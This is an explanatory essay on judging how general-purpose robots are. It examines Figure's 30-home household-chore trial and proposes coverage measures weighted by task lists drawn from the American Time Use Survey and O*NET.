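# Measuring how general robots are against inventories of human tasks

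## The claim that a robot is general, and how a task list can check it

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that perceives and acts in the physical world through a robot or other machine. It includes driverless cars, warehouse robots and humanoids, which are robots shaped roughly like people. For decades engineers built most robots for a single job. Several companies now want to sell one robot that does many jobs, which they call "general-purpose". Figure, a San Jose company founded in 2022, describes its products as "autonomous general-purpose humanoid robots" for factories, warehouses and homes, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026).

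The full ambition behind such phrases is general robotic autonomy, the claimed ability of one robot system to do most physical tasks people do, in ordinary places, without human control. In *The Realistic Pathway to Home*, Agility Robotics, another maker of humanoids, compares this with driving. A driverless car has to stay on the road and can only go forwards, backwards, left and right, while a general-purpose humanoid would have to go wherever people go and help with the large range of things they do there. Agility thinks humanoids are not yet capable enough for the home and should train in controlled places first.

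### Scripts, remote control and autonomy

A robot can move in a lifelike way without deciding anything. A traditional industrial robot follows a path that an engineer has programmed, and the factory keeps each part where the program requires it to be. This works very well. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) cites an International Federation of Robotics figure of five million industrial robots in operation in 2025. But if a part is a few centimetres out of place, a purely scripted arm will miss it.

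A person can also drive the robot remotely while watching through its cameras, which roboticists call teleoperation. The company 1X is taking early-access orders for NEO, a home humanoid, at $20,000. Salvador reports that NEO will arrive with basic autonomy and that owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated chores. The arrangement also gives 1X training data, since skilled operators produce good examples, as the blog post *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* explains.

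An autonomous robot chooses its own movements based on its sensor readings. Roboticists call the part that chooses them a policy, and it is usually a neural network. Many recent policies start from a robot foundation model, a large network that a developer first trains on a broad body of data (pretraining) and then adapts to particular tasks with a smaller amount (fine-tuning). One common design, the vision-language-action model, turns camera images and instructions in words into movement. Figure's *Helix* is one such model, with a slow part that handles high-level goals and a fast part that issues motor commands 200 times a second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes the next version, in which the fast part uses cameras in the head and palms, touch sensors in the fingertips and measurements of the robot's posture to control every joint from the legs to the fingers.

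A robot can work autonomously without being general. Figure's previous humanoid, Figure 02, spent ten months of 2025 at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where it picked up sheet-metal parts and positioned them for welding. It moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, but this was one task in one area, which BMW had fitted with extra safety barriers and partitions. Conversely, a teleoperated robot may complete a long list of chores, but much of its versatility comes from the operator.

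### Thirty homes

In September 2026 Figure published a result that bears more directly on generality. Adcock (2026) announced it on X, calling "doing work in unseen places" the "holy grail" of robotics, and said that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test this. The robot, a Figure 03 running a new model called Helix 2.5, did three chores: tidying toys in a living room, folding towels and making a bed.

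New homes are harder for robots than they may seem. Physical Intelligence, a company that builds robot foundation models, argued in *π0.5* (2025) that the biggest challenge in robotics is doing even a simple task correctly in a new setting or with new objects, ahead of feats of agility. Beds differ in height, towels differ in thickness, and the gap between the bed and the wall may be narrow. Earlier versions of Helix had unloaded dishwashers and tidied rooms, but Figure had trained them on data from the places where they would work.

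Figure pretrained Helix 2.5 only on Index, its dataset of recordings people make of everyday tasks. More than 90,000 people contribute to Index each week, according to Fox (2026), *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*. Figure then fine-tuned the model separately for each chore, using data from locations other than the 30 test homes. The most detailed account available of Figure's write-up is in Korean, by Park (2026), *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*. Figure collected no data in the 30 homes. It also kept the test toys, towels and bedding out of the fine-tuning data, using an AI model and then human reviewers to check for overlaps. For each chore, it used one frozen version of the network in all 30 homes. Before each trial, staff scattered the toys, dropped the towels without controlling how they fell, and messed up the bedding.

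Figure calls this "zero-shot" generalisation, which means handling a case without having trained on it. The term applies here only to the homes and the objects, because the robot had trained on all three chores. One shared foundation model became three separate policies, so no single finished network did all three chores.

The scoring was strict in some respects. Depending on the task, the robot had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, fold four towels and put them in a basket, or place two pillows and both upper corners of the duvet at the head of the bed and spread the duvet flat. Figure gave no partial credit in the headline rate. Leaving a folded towel outside the basket counted as a failure, as did any trial in which a person had to step in for safety. The time limits were looser, at a minute per toy, three minutes per towel, and a minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet.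 A robot could spend 12 minutes on four towels and still succeed. In the video that Figure released, four towels took a little over five minutes, as the Chinese outlet Zhidx (智东西) noted in *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务* (2026).

Figure ran 140 trials of each chore. For comparison, it tested a policy with the same design and the same fine-tuning data but no pretraining on Index.

| Chore | Without Index pretraining | With Index pretraining |
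|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making the bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

(Figure's text gives the combined rate without pretraining as 9%, and some press accounts repeat that. The counts in its chart come to 8.3%.)

The comparison is the most informative part of the trial because the two policies differed only in pretraining. The jump from 8% to 56% is therefore good evidence that pretraining by watching people improved the robot's behaviour in places it had never been. The Chinese outlet ifanr (爱范儿) reports in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) that Figure ran the evaluation blind and that none of the three chores made up more than 1.90% of the Index data.

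The robot also failed 183 times. It did worst with the toys, probably largely because of the scoring rule. If every item in a chore had the same independent chance of success, a 62% rate on four towels would mean about 89% per towel, and a 40% rate on 14 toys would mean about 94% per toy. These numbers are rough, since failures surely cluster in awkward rooms, but they suggest that the longest chore scored lowest because it gave the robot the most chances to fail.

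The technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园) reported harsher conclusions from two people in the industry in *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). Tony Zhao, who runs the rival home-robot company Sunday Robotics, wrote that useful work is generalisation plus reliability. Sunday's own system had succeeded in 778 of 785 attempts at folding clothes, but each attempt was a single garment, so the two rates are not comparable. Nikolai Ensslen, a co-founder of the motion-control company Synapticon, went further, saying the numbers prove that Figure's method cannot generalise. By his definition, a system generalises if it works in a new place every time.

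Ensslen's standard seems too strict a definition of the word. A policy that succeeds in more than half of its attempts in unfamiliar homes, where its counterpart almost always fails, has transferred some of what it learned. Zhao's point is harder to answer, because a household that has to check on the robot after every chore is spared little work. Ensslen, Zhao and Figure agree about the data but disagree about how reliable a robot must be to be credited with a skill. Figure also cautions that it has not solved general humanoid robotics.

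### What the number thirty counts

Testing the robot in 30 homes covers only one aspect of generality, variety of place, and only to a limited extent. All the homes were rentals in a single metropolitan area, and GeekPark's writer thought they still looked like 30 well-lit show flats. The robot attempted each chore 140 times, or four or five times per home on average.

The trial covered three chores, which Figure picked. According to Park, the chores together involve both rigid objects and soft cloth and require two-handed coordination and control of the whole body. Those are sensible reasons for an engineer, but three hand-picked chores cannot show what fraction of housework the robot can do, and adding more homes would not help. The trial did not include cooking, cleaning a bathroom, ironing, carrying out the rubbish or minding a toddler.

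In an invented example, a household does 20 hours of housework a week and spends one of those hours on towels, toys and beds. A robot that never failed at these three chores would cover a twentieth of the housework. That share would be the same if Figure repeated the trial in 3,000 homes with a perfect score.

The same gap appears in other claims of generality. Figure reported that the first Helix generalised to thousands of new objects, which is a claim about variety of objects. In November 2026 Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a rival humanoid, dismissed most humanoid demonstrations as staged, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. He said that if someone moves the table an apple is on, the robot cannot find the apple. Five days later Adcock posted a 41-second clip of a Figure 03 finding an apple after someone moved the table. The clip is a fair reply to the charge that the robot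 was replaying a fixed motion, but it covers only one apple and one table. Calling a robot "general-purpose" means little unless the speaker specifies the tasks, places and conditions.

Measuring what share of people's physical tasks a robot can do requires a list of those tasks. Governments already keep such records. Time-use surveys ask a sample of people to log what they did over a day and for how long, and O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, describes occupations and the tasks they involve. These are task inventories, meaning systematic lists of human activities or work tasks made for purposes other than testing robots. They are useful here because no robot maker chose the entries. The recordings described in Figure's *Introducing Index* are not a good substitute, although they include everything from laundry to changing oil and cleaning up cat litter. The contributors are paid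 volunteers who record what they happen to do or choose to film, so the mix of tasks presumably reflects who signed up.

The question is whether such inventories can support a principled measure of coverage, the weighted share of an inventory's tasks that a robot can do to a stated standard of ability.

### Nilsson's employment test

The idea is older than the current robots. Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist who had worked on Shakey, one of the first mobile robots able to plan its own actions, proposed a version of it in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, a 2005 article in *AI Magazine*. The best-known test of machine intelligence at the time was Alan Turing's, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. Nilsson proposed replacing it with an "employment test". To pass, machines must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily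 do for pay, and their progress is measured by the fraction of those jobs they can do acceptably. If a list held 1,000 jobs and machines could do 50 of them, the score would be 5%.

Unlike the 30-home trial, this measure uses a list of jobs that exists before anyone builds the machine, and a maker cannot raise the score by repeating a favourite demonstration. But it fits robots imperfectly. Much paid work happens at a desk, so a program with no body could score well. Housework is mostly unpaid and would count only where somebody earns a living from it. The measure also counts only whole jobs, so a robot that can only make beds scores zero because it cannot do the rest of a hotel housekeeper's work. Finally, the score depends heavily on the meaning of "acceptably", on which Zhao and Figure disagree.

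Nilsson also saw that engineers could in principle raise the score by building a special machine for each job, which he did not think was the right route to human-level AI. He argued for general-purpose, educable systems that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do. Breadth, the number of tasks a system can do now, is different from adaptability, which is how readily it learns a task it cannot yet do. A warehouse full of single-purpose machines would have great breadth and no adaptability, while a robot that can do very few tasks but learns a new chore in an afternoon would have little breadth and great adaptability.

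Helix 2.5 is more interesting on the second count than the first. ifanr reports that it needed half as much task-specific data as Helix 02 to reach a similar success rate, and that it did so across 30 unseen homes, while the older model had worked in one familiar place. Figure also trained models on one, two, four and eight times a base quantity of Index data and found that the error in predicting the robot's next movement fell smoothly with each doubling. Figure has not yet shown that chore completion follows the same curve. Neither result is enough to work out how much data a fourth chore would need.

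## What time-use surveys and occupational task lists record

The American Time Use Survey covers people's whole days, including paid work and unpaid activities, but contains almost nothing about what they do at work. O*NET breaks hundreds of jobs into tasks and leaves out unpaid activities.

### How the American Time Use Survey works

The US Census Bureau has run the *American Time Use Survey* for the Bureau of Labor Statistics since January 2003. The survey draws on households that have finished their interviews for the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly employment survey. It selects one person aged 15 or over at random from each household and interviews them once, by telephone. About 6,100 people took part in 2025, according to the latest release (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026).

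The interviewer asks about the 24 hours that ended at 4 a.m. that day. The respondent goes through them in order, naming each activity and how long it lasted. For everything except sleep, washing and other personal care, the interviewer also asks where the respondent was and who else was there. If the respondent was doing two things at once, the interviewer asks which was the main one, and records the first one mentioned if the respondent cannot choose. Researchers call each stretch of the day an episode.

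The Bureau assigns each person a day of the week in advance. Half of the diaries cover a Saturday or Sunday, which improves the weekend figures. Statisticians weight the diaries so that weekends count for two-sevenths of the total.

After the interview, a coder gives each episode a six-digit code. The first two digits give one of 17 major categories, the next two a group within it, and the last two a specific activity. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey Activity Lexicon* (2025) lists everyday phrases under each code. Household activities are 02, housework is 0201, and interior cleaning is 020101, which includes vacuuming, cleaning the toilet, making the bed and picking up toys. Folding clean laundry falls under 020102, along with ironing and bringing in the washing. The three chores in Figure's thirty-home trial therefore fall under two codes, and the coded diary does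 not give a separate time for any of them.

Coders sort activities mostly by purpose rather than by movement. Mopping the kitchen floor counts as kitchen clean-up, while mopping other floors counts as interior cleaning. Making breakfast for a son is food preparation, not childcare, and driving to a stadium is leisure. This suits economists, but an engineer would regard mopping any floor as the same skill.

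### The average day's housework

Americans aged 15 and over averaged 119 minutes a day on household activities in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities and percent of the civilian population* gives the breakdown in hours, converted to minutes in the table.

| Household activity | Minutes a day, averaged over everyone | People who did it on a given day | Minutes among those who did it |
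|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing food and drink | 34 | 62% | 55 |
| Cleaning indoors | 20 | 23% | 83 |
| Lawn, garden and houseplants | 11 | 10% | 114 |
| Laundry | 10 | 16% | 63 |
| Household management, such as paying bills | 10 | 19% | 55 |
| Kitchen clean-up | 9 | 25% | 35 |
| Pets | 8 | 20% | 44 |
| Indoor repairs and decoration | 4 | 3% | 116 |
| Outdoor repairs and decoration | 3 | 2% | 137 |
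| Vehicle repair and maintenance | 2 | 2% | 95 |

The first column is an average over the whole population, including people who did none of the activity that day. Gardening averages 11 minutes because one person in ten spent nearly two hours on it. The figures also vary between groups. Women averaged 143 minutes of household activities and men 95, and women spent almost four times as long as men on laundry.

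The 2025 figures include no diaries for 30 September to 11 November, because a federal government shutdown stopped the interviews for six weeks. The figures use diaries from the rest of the quarter to represent those days. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that its data have shown little seasonal variation in the past, but the gap presumably distorts the figures for autumn jobs such as raking leaves more than the totals.

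### Diaries in other countries

The Harmonised European Time Use Surveys (HETUS) follow common guidelines from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. The 2018 guidelines have 116 codes at the most detailed level, up from 108, and add a diary column for whether the person used a computer or smart device. Coders also assign codes to secondary activities, according to Eurostat's notes on the data, so a diary can show that someone was ironing while looking after a child.

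The Multinational Time Use Study (MTUS) puts existing national surveys into a common format. Its staff built it over several decades from datasets that statistical institutes agreed to share (Centre for Time Use Research, 2016). A later guide describes files that keep each day's activities in sequence, which would help show what usually comes before or after a chore (Centre for Time Use Research, 2021). The United Nations publishes a standard list of activities, the International Classification of Activities for Time-Use Statistics (ICATUS), for countries to use in their own surveys. ICATUS has a separate division for producing goods for a household's own use, including fetching water and gathering firewood. Americans spend hardly any time on these jobs, so a coverage figure based on the American survey would reflect American life.

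### What the diary leaves out

The biggest omission is what people do alongside their main activity. The main exception in the American survey is care of children under 13. Adults living with a child of that age spent an average of 5.1 hours a day with a child in their care while doing something else, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and 1.2 of those hours overlapped with household activities. The published housework figures count that time only as cooking or cleaning. If a robot takes over the cooking, the parent still has to watch the toddler, and if the parent leaves the house, the robot has to do both. The diary's main categories do not separate these two cases. After the diary, interviewers also ask about care for elderly people, but not about other things done at the same time, such as listening for the oven timer.

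Brief acts mostly go unrecorded too. The activity list includes some of them, such as locking up the house, pouring a glass of water and checking that the car is locked. But a respondent has to remember the act a day later and think it worth mentioning on the telephone. People are more likely to report making dinner from six until seven than opening a stiff jar, wiping up a spill or moving the cat.

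A one-day diary is also a poor way to record rare events. The list includes putting out a kitchen fire and collecting water from a burst pipe as examples under a catch-all code at the end of the household category. If the average person deals with a burst pipe once every ten years, the chance that it happens on the diary day is one in 3,650, so a year's 6,100 interviews would yield one or two cases. The Bureau does not publish estimates based on so few respondents.

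Paid work is the last large gap. Americans aged 15 or over spent an average of 3.03 hours a day working in 2025, including weekends and people without jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics table reports this time as a single line, "Working", which doesn't distinguish a surgeon's shift from a roofer's. The bureau's coding rules count an activity as work when the respondent did it for a job, so the time a hotel housekeeper spends making beds is not included in the interior cleaning figure.

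### How O*NET describes a job

O*NET organises tasks by occupation. The current release, version 31.0 of August 2026, has 1,016 occupational titles, and the programme has gathered data from workers or experts for 912 of them, according to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026). O*NET lists 18,838 task statements, an average of about 20 per occupation. O*NET's *Maids and Housekeeping Cleaners* includes keeping storage areas and carts tidy and well stocked, moving linens and supplies on wheeled carts, and cleaning rooms and hallways. These three tasks are rated 86, 85 and 84 out of 100 for importance.

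Task statements belong to a single occupation, so the same activity can appear many times in different words. To make jobs comparable, O*NET's analysts link tasks to a separate hierarchy of work activities that cuts across occupations:

- 2,087 detailed work activities,
- 332 intermediate work activities,
- 41 generalised work activities, such as handling and moving objects.

O*NET's *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs* lists each detailed activity under exactly one intermediate activity, and each intermediate activity under exactly one generalised activity. A task, however, can be linked to more than one detailed activity. O*NET lists 24,087 links between tasks and detailed activities, an average of between 11 and 12 for each detailed activity. A researcher can therefore count a robot's achievements at any of four levels, and the choice affects the result.

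Workers in each occupation, or experts on it, rate the tasks. O*NET's *Task Ratings* covers 911 occupations and has three scales, for importance, relevance to the job, and frequency. O*NET's *Task Categories* gives the seven steps of the frequency scale:

1. Yearly or less
2. More than yearly
3. More than monthly
4. More than weekly
5. Daily
6. Several times daily
7. Hourly or more

O*NET publishes the percentage of respondents who chose each step on its task frequency scale. For a hypothetical task, 10% of housekeepers might answer "daily", 60% "several times daily" and 30% "hourly or more". These answers record how often workers do a task, not how long it takes. A nurse might glance at a monitor every hour and spend three hours on a medication round once a day. The glance would score higher on frequency, although the round takes up far more of the shift. Converting the answers into shares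 of working time requires further assumptions.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts employment in each occupation, which O*NET does not. O*NET added the Bureau's latest employment totals and its projections for 2025–2035 to its websites in October 2026. Researchers can attach these totals to the task lists because both agencies base their codes on the government's Standard Occupational Classification, to which O*NET adds two digits. Where O*NET divides one standard occupation into several, the Bureau usually has a single total for the whole group, so the researcher has to divide it by some rule, such as an even split. The totals count jobs rather than hours, so a part-time job weighs as much as a full-time one unless the researcher corrects for that.

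These features have made O*NET the usual starting point for measuring how AI could affect work. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, reviewed 19 core studies on the subject and found that 16 used O*NET data. They wrote the review for the O*NET programme, where Lewis works, but the count is easy to check. Many of the recent studies match records of how people use chatbots to O*NET's tasks or intermediate activities. This method has no obvious equivalent for robots because hardly anyone has a general-purpose robot.

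### What O*NET leaves out

O*NET omits unpaid work by design. It includes cleaning a hotel room, which people do for wages, but not a parent cleaning a child's bedroom. For some chores, a paid occupation is a fair substitute, so a researcher could use the housekeeper's task list to describe housework. The list would fit imperfectly, because a hotel room is designed for fast cleaning and a family bathroom has the family's belongings in it.

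Even within paid work, a task statement is a summary written for a competent adult. "Clean rooms" does not mention crouching to see under the bed, working out whether a crumpled receipt is rubbish, or leaving quietly on finding the guest asleep. People do these things without thinking, but a robot's designers have to account for each one. Separate Bureau of Labor Statistics figures on the physical demands of jobs add a little of the missing detail. In 2024, more than 95% of maids and housekeeping cleaners had to work in low postures, and 43% had to reach at or below shoulder height frequently. O*NET also rates each occupation on many abilities and working conditions. But these figures and ratings describe whole jobs, so they don't show which tasks require crouching.

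O*NET asks workers to rate their own tasks and has long invited them to add any that are missing from their occupation's list. Version 31.0 contains 338 new or revised statements that O*NET proposes to include in future surveys. The main list changes slowly. The August 2026 release updated the task ratings for 205 occupations, less than a quarter of the total, so the ratings for some jobs are several years old. The ratings describe jobs in the United States, where farms, building sites and kitchens may have equipment that workers elsewhere lack.

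O*NET's independence from AI is part of its appeal as a yardstick, but in the past year the programme has begun to use machine learning alongside experts to produce some ratings, including those for work styles and vocational interests. Workers and occupational experts still provide the task ratings, which matter most for coverage.

### Putting the two together

The diary accounts for all 24 hours of the day but has only one entry for the 3.03 hours of work. O*NET can open up that entry. The procedure has three steps:

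1. Take the average minutes for each unpaid activity directly from the diary.
2. Divide the 182 minutes of work among occupations in proportion to the hours people work in each, using employment counts and typical hours.
3. Divide each occupation's minutes among its O*NET tasks.

If housekeepers accounted for 1% of all the hours Americans work, they would receive 1.8 of the 182 minutes, and the ratings for their tasks would determine how that time was divided between cleaning rooms and restocking carts. Home and paid tasks then appear in one list, where a parent making a bed at home and a housekeeper making one in a hotel each have their own minutes. The diary gives every minute exactly one code, so no minute is counted twice.

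The diaries can't replace the employment counts, even though the government also collects respondents' occupations, because the sample is too small. On weekdays 49% of people did some work, compared with 18% on weekends and holidays. Half of the diaries fall on weekends, so only about 2,000 of the 6,100 include any work. That is about two people for each of the 900 occupations.

Time-use surveys and O*NET task lists match only roughly. Workers do not spend all their time at work on O*NET tasks. Participants in a workshop described in the National Research Council's *Time-Use Measurement and Research* (2000) noted that people at work also eat, groom themselves, chat, and look for a plumber to fix something at home. Dividing all 182 minutes among job tasks therefore overstates the time those tasks take. The two sources also word activities differently, so someone has to decide which O*NET tasks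 count as "interior cleaning". They also have to decide whether a robot that has shown it can make beds in houses should get credit for making them in hotels.

### Which activities a robot could take over

The share of human time that a robot's tasks cover depends on the total used as the denominator. That total should exclude sleep, because Americans sleep nine hours a day and a robot can't do it for them. Counting those hours would lower every robot's score regardless of what it can do.

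Economists valuing unpaid work also had to decide which activities to count, and Margaret Reid proposed a test in 1934. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis uses a version called the "third person" criterion, which counts an activity as household production if someone would pay another person to do it. Childcare counts because parents pay for it, but watching television does not, because nobody pays another person to do it for them. A coverage measure using this rule would keep an activity in its denominator if a person could hand it to someone else and still get the benefit.

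The rule does not mention robots, so a company cannot shrink the denominator by declaring a task beyond machines. It also does not depend on whether people enjoy the activity. Gardening counts whether people love it or resent it, because either way they could hire a gardener.

Applied to the American diary for 2025, the rule removes sleep and other personal care (9.80 hours), leisure and sports (5.16), eating and drinking (1.21) and education (0.44). Worship goes too, as does time spent with doctors and hairdressers, since the customer has to be there. Personal calls and messages are mostly social, and nobody can classify the time that respondents forgot or declined to describe, so it seems best to leave both out. About 6.7 hours remain:

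| What remains | Hours a day |
|---|---|
| Paid work and related activities | 3.32 |
| Household activities | 1.99 |
| Shopping and arranging services | 0.59 |
| Caring for and helping other people | 0.64 |
| Volunteering, with related travel | 0.15 |

Half of delegable activity is unpaid, so a measure built on O*NET alone would omit it, including most of what makers of home robots say they want to automate. A measure of general robotic autonomy would also need to exclude tasks that are delegable but not physical, such as filling in a tax form. Most of these tasks are paid work, and O*NET's task lists can be used to identify them.

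When self-care is excluded, the time spent helping other people wash, dress or eat stays in the denominator, because the diary records the helper's time as care or as work. The rule does omit the effort of a disabled person who manages alone with great difficulty and would gladly accept a robot's help.

The diary classifies each journey by its purpose, so travel is spread across the categories. The travel lines in the detailed table add up to almost exactly an hour a day. Excluding a film at the cinema from the denominator also excludes the drive there, even though a chauffeur or a driverless car could do the driving. Someone measuring the coverage of driverless cars would want to count that hour, or at least the part people spend driving, which the published table does not list separately.

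Childcare is harder to classify because only part of it can be delegated. The national accountants include all of it, and parents do pay nannies to bathe, feed and play with children, but paying someone to attend a school play does not replace the parent's attendance. The diary's codes do not separate the service to the child from the relationship. Physical care, which averages nine minutes a day over the whole population, combines changing nappies with cuddling. Playing, reading, talking and attending events add another seven minutes, out of a total of about 400 minutes. Including those seven minutes hardly affects a national figure, though it matters much more for parents of small children. The 5.1 hours of background supervision matter more still. Counting them would mean counting some minutes twice, but leaving them out gives a robot full credit for cooking even if it cannot be left with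 the baby.

Companionship raises the same difficulty outside the family. The diary records an ordinary visit to a friend as socialising, which averages 35 minutes a day, and the rule excludes it because a friend who sends a substitute has not visited. But when families pay companions to sit with elderly relatives, those hours count in the denominator as paid work. Including all socialising would enlarge the denominator by about 9%. It is probably better to leave socialising out of the main figure and publish a second figure that includes it, so that readers can see how much the choice changes the result.

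## Coverage as a weighted share of a task list

Once someone has a task list and has settled which tasks belong in the denominator, coverage is a weighted average. For a list of n tasks:

C = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

C is coverage, and the subscripts identify the tasks. Each w is a task's weight, which might be the minutes a day people spend on it. Each a is the robot's ability at that task, from 0 to 1. To find C, multiply each w by its a, add the products, and divide by the total weight. C ranges from 0, for a robot that can do nothing on the list, to 1, for a robot that can do all of it.

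The ability score a can be 1 if the robot meets the ability criterion (the place, reliability, speed and other conditions the tester sets) and 0 if it does not. It can also be a success rate, so a robot that folds the towels properly six times in ten gets 0.6.

The choice of scoring rule matters for current robots. Suppose a household spends one of its 20 weekly hours of housework on towels, toys and beds, split equally. Weighting each task by the success rate Helix 2.5 achieved in Figure's trial (62% for towels, 40% for toys and 67% for beds) gives coverage of 2.8%. Counting a task as fully covered if the robot succeeds at least 60% of the time gives 3.3%, because the towels and beds qualify, while a 95% threshold gives zero.

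In its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its chatbot Claude, Anthropic estimated the share of each occupation that Claude can perform. It weighted each task by Claude's success rate and by the task's importance to the job. Claude did well on large parts of some jobs, including data entry and database design. Its success rate was lower on tasks that would take a person longer.

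### One household, five tasks

An invented household spends 65 minutes a day on five tasks, and its robot can do three of them.

| Task | Minutes a day | Can the robot do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 40 | No |
| Laundry | 10 | Yes |
| Washing-up | 10 | Yes |
| Taking out rubbish | 2 | Yes |
| Lifting a frail person | 3 | No |

If every task counts equally, coverage is 3 out of 5, or 60%. If each task counts by the time it takes, coverage is 22 minutes out of 65, or 34%. Multiplying each task's weight by the robot's success rate (90% for laundry, 80% for washing-up and 98% for rubbish) lowers the two figures to 54% and 29%.

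A robot that could only cook would reverse the order, covering 20% of the tasks but 62% of the time. A robot that can do many short tasks therefore looks more general by count than by time, and the reverse holds for one that can do a few long tasks. The share of time minus the share of tasks equals the covariance of weight and ability (how far the two rise and fall together) divided by the average weight. For the first robot, the covariance is −3.4 and the average weight is 13 minutes, so the difference is −26 percentage points.

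If robots, like Claude, fail more often at longer tasks, the covariance will usually be negative and a count of tasks will overstate the share of time robots can save. Figure's robot did worst at its longest chore, though three chores are too few to establish a pattern.

### Choosing the weights

None of the usual weights is correct for every purpose.

| Weight | Question | Whose interests it favours |
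|---|---|---|
| Equal | How many entries on the list can the robot do? | Whoever drew up the list, and makers of robots with many small skills |
| Time | How much of people's time on these tasks could the robot take over? | People who spend long hours on a task, paid or unpaid |
| Employment | How much of the nation's paid work can the robot do, counting each worker equally? | Workers in large occupations, and officials planning for job losses |
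| Wages | How much of the wage bill pays for tasks the robot can do? | Employers and investors, who save most where pay is high |
| Stated wish for help | How much of the help people want can the robot give? | The people surveyed |

In the invented household, wage weights could be the cost of hiring someone for each task. At $30 an hour for a cook or a carer and $18 an hour for the rest, the household's work costs $28.10 a day. The robot can do $6.60 worth of it, so coverage is 23%. But a carer won't come for only three minutes to lift someone out of bed. If the carer charges for a full hour, coverage drops to 12%, although neither the robot nor the work has changed.

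Weighting tasks by stated wishes gives another figure. Suppose the household divides 100 points according to how much it wants help with each task, giving 50 to lifting, 20 to washing-up, 15 to laundry, 10 to cooking, which it enjoys, and 5 to rubbish. Coverage is then 40%. The figure depends on who assigns the points, since the frail person and a teenager who does the washing-up would probably disagree. People may also find it hard to say how much they want help from a machine they have never used. Still, this is the only one of the five weights that reflects how much a task matters to the person who depends on it. Weighting by possible harm would also count against this robot, because lifting and cooking are the dangerous tasks.

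Employment weights need a national list, but unlike equal weights, they stop a rare occupation from counting as much as a common one. They also show where developers concentrate their efforts. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 test tasks, with the distribution of human employment. Summarizing that study, *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the benchmarks lean towards software development and do not represent the full range of work. A developer's agent could score very well across those benchmarks and still cover little of the work most people do.

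Wage weights favour office work. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, a working paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided the work of American employees among O\*NET tasks. They measured labour in full-time equivalents, where one unit is 2,080 hours a year, so a half-time job counts as half. Tasks that software built on language models could speed up by at least half made up 42% of this labour but about 52% of the wage bill. For manual tasks, including hands-on care and service, the difference runs the other way. Their figures imply that a robot able to do every manual task would cover about 29% of the labour and 20% of the wage bill. (A language model sorted the tasks into manual and cognitive, and the sample covers only about 65% of American labour.)

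Wage and employment weights also leave out unpaid work unless someone assigns it a price. This omits more of women's work than men's, because women do more of the housework. For a claim about general robotic autonomy, which includes the home, weighting tasks by time seems the best default. It covers both paid and unpaid work and counts an hour of a cleaner's work the same as an hour of a lawyer's. It undervalues brief but vital tasks such as lifting, which is a good reason to publish a second figure as well.

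### Recovering time shares from O\*NET

Bouquet and Sheffi convert O\*NET's frequency answers into shares of an occupation's work in four steps.

1. O\*NET asks workers whether a task is part of their job, and only those who say yes give a frequency. The method puts everyone else in an extra category, "never", and scales the other answers down to match.
2. It turns each category into a number of times a year: 0 for never, then 1, 4, 24, 104, 260, 780 and 2,080 for the seven steps from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". There are about 260 working days in a year and 2,080 working hours.
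3. It averages these numbers over all the workers, which gives the expected number of times a year that a worker does the task.
4. It divides this number by the total for all the tasks in the occupation, so that the shares add up to 100%.

A hypothetical task is done by 95% of housekeepers, of whom 10% do it daily, 60% several times a day and 30% hourly or more. The expected number of times a housekeeper does it in a year is 0.95 × (0.10 × 260 + 0.60 × 780 + 0.30 × 2,080), or about 1,062. If the expected numbers for all housekeeping tasks add up to 10,000, this one counts as 10.6% of the job. If housekeeping takes up 1.8 minutes of the average American's day, the task's weight in a national list would be about 0.2 minutes.

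Bouquet and Sheffi kept 11,775 of 12,495 tasks, in 661 occupations, after removing those with unstable estimates. They found that work is concentrated in a few tasks, with the three largest taking up about 31% of the work in the average occupation. For the whole economy, they matched the data to broader census occupations, which left 8,491 tasks. The largest 1% of these, about 85 tasks, accounted for 18% of labour, and the largest 10% for 61%. A robot that could do only the other 90% of tasks would seem almost completely general by count but would cover 39% of the labour.

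Other researchers have used O\*NET's ratings of importance or relevance as weights, or given each "core" task twice the weight of a supplemental one. These are poor substitutes for time, because the estimated time shares correlate only moderately with importance (about 0.5) and less with relevance or core status. Importance ratings can also be nearly equal within a job, so the housekeepers' three tasks rated 86, 85 and 84 out of 100 would get almost the same weight, however long each one takes.

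### When tasks do not last equally long

The fourth step treats frequency as time, which is correct only if every task in an occupation takes equally long each time it is done. A task's true share of time is its frequency times its duration, divided by the sum of that product over all the tasks. Bouquet and Sheffi set every duration to one because O\*NET does not record durations.

The error can be very large. The nurse in the earlier example glances at a monitor once an hour and does one three-hour medication round a day. If each glance takes a minute and these are the only two tasks, the frequency method assigns 89% of the time to the glances and 11% to the round, when the real shares are 4% and 96%. A machine that watched the monitor would appear to do most of the work while saving the nurse about eight minutes a day.

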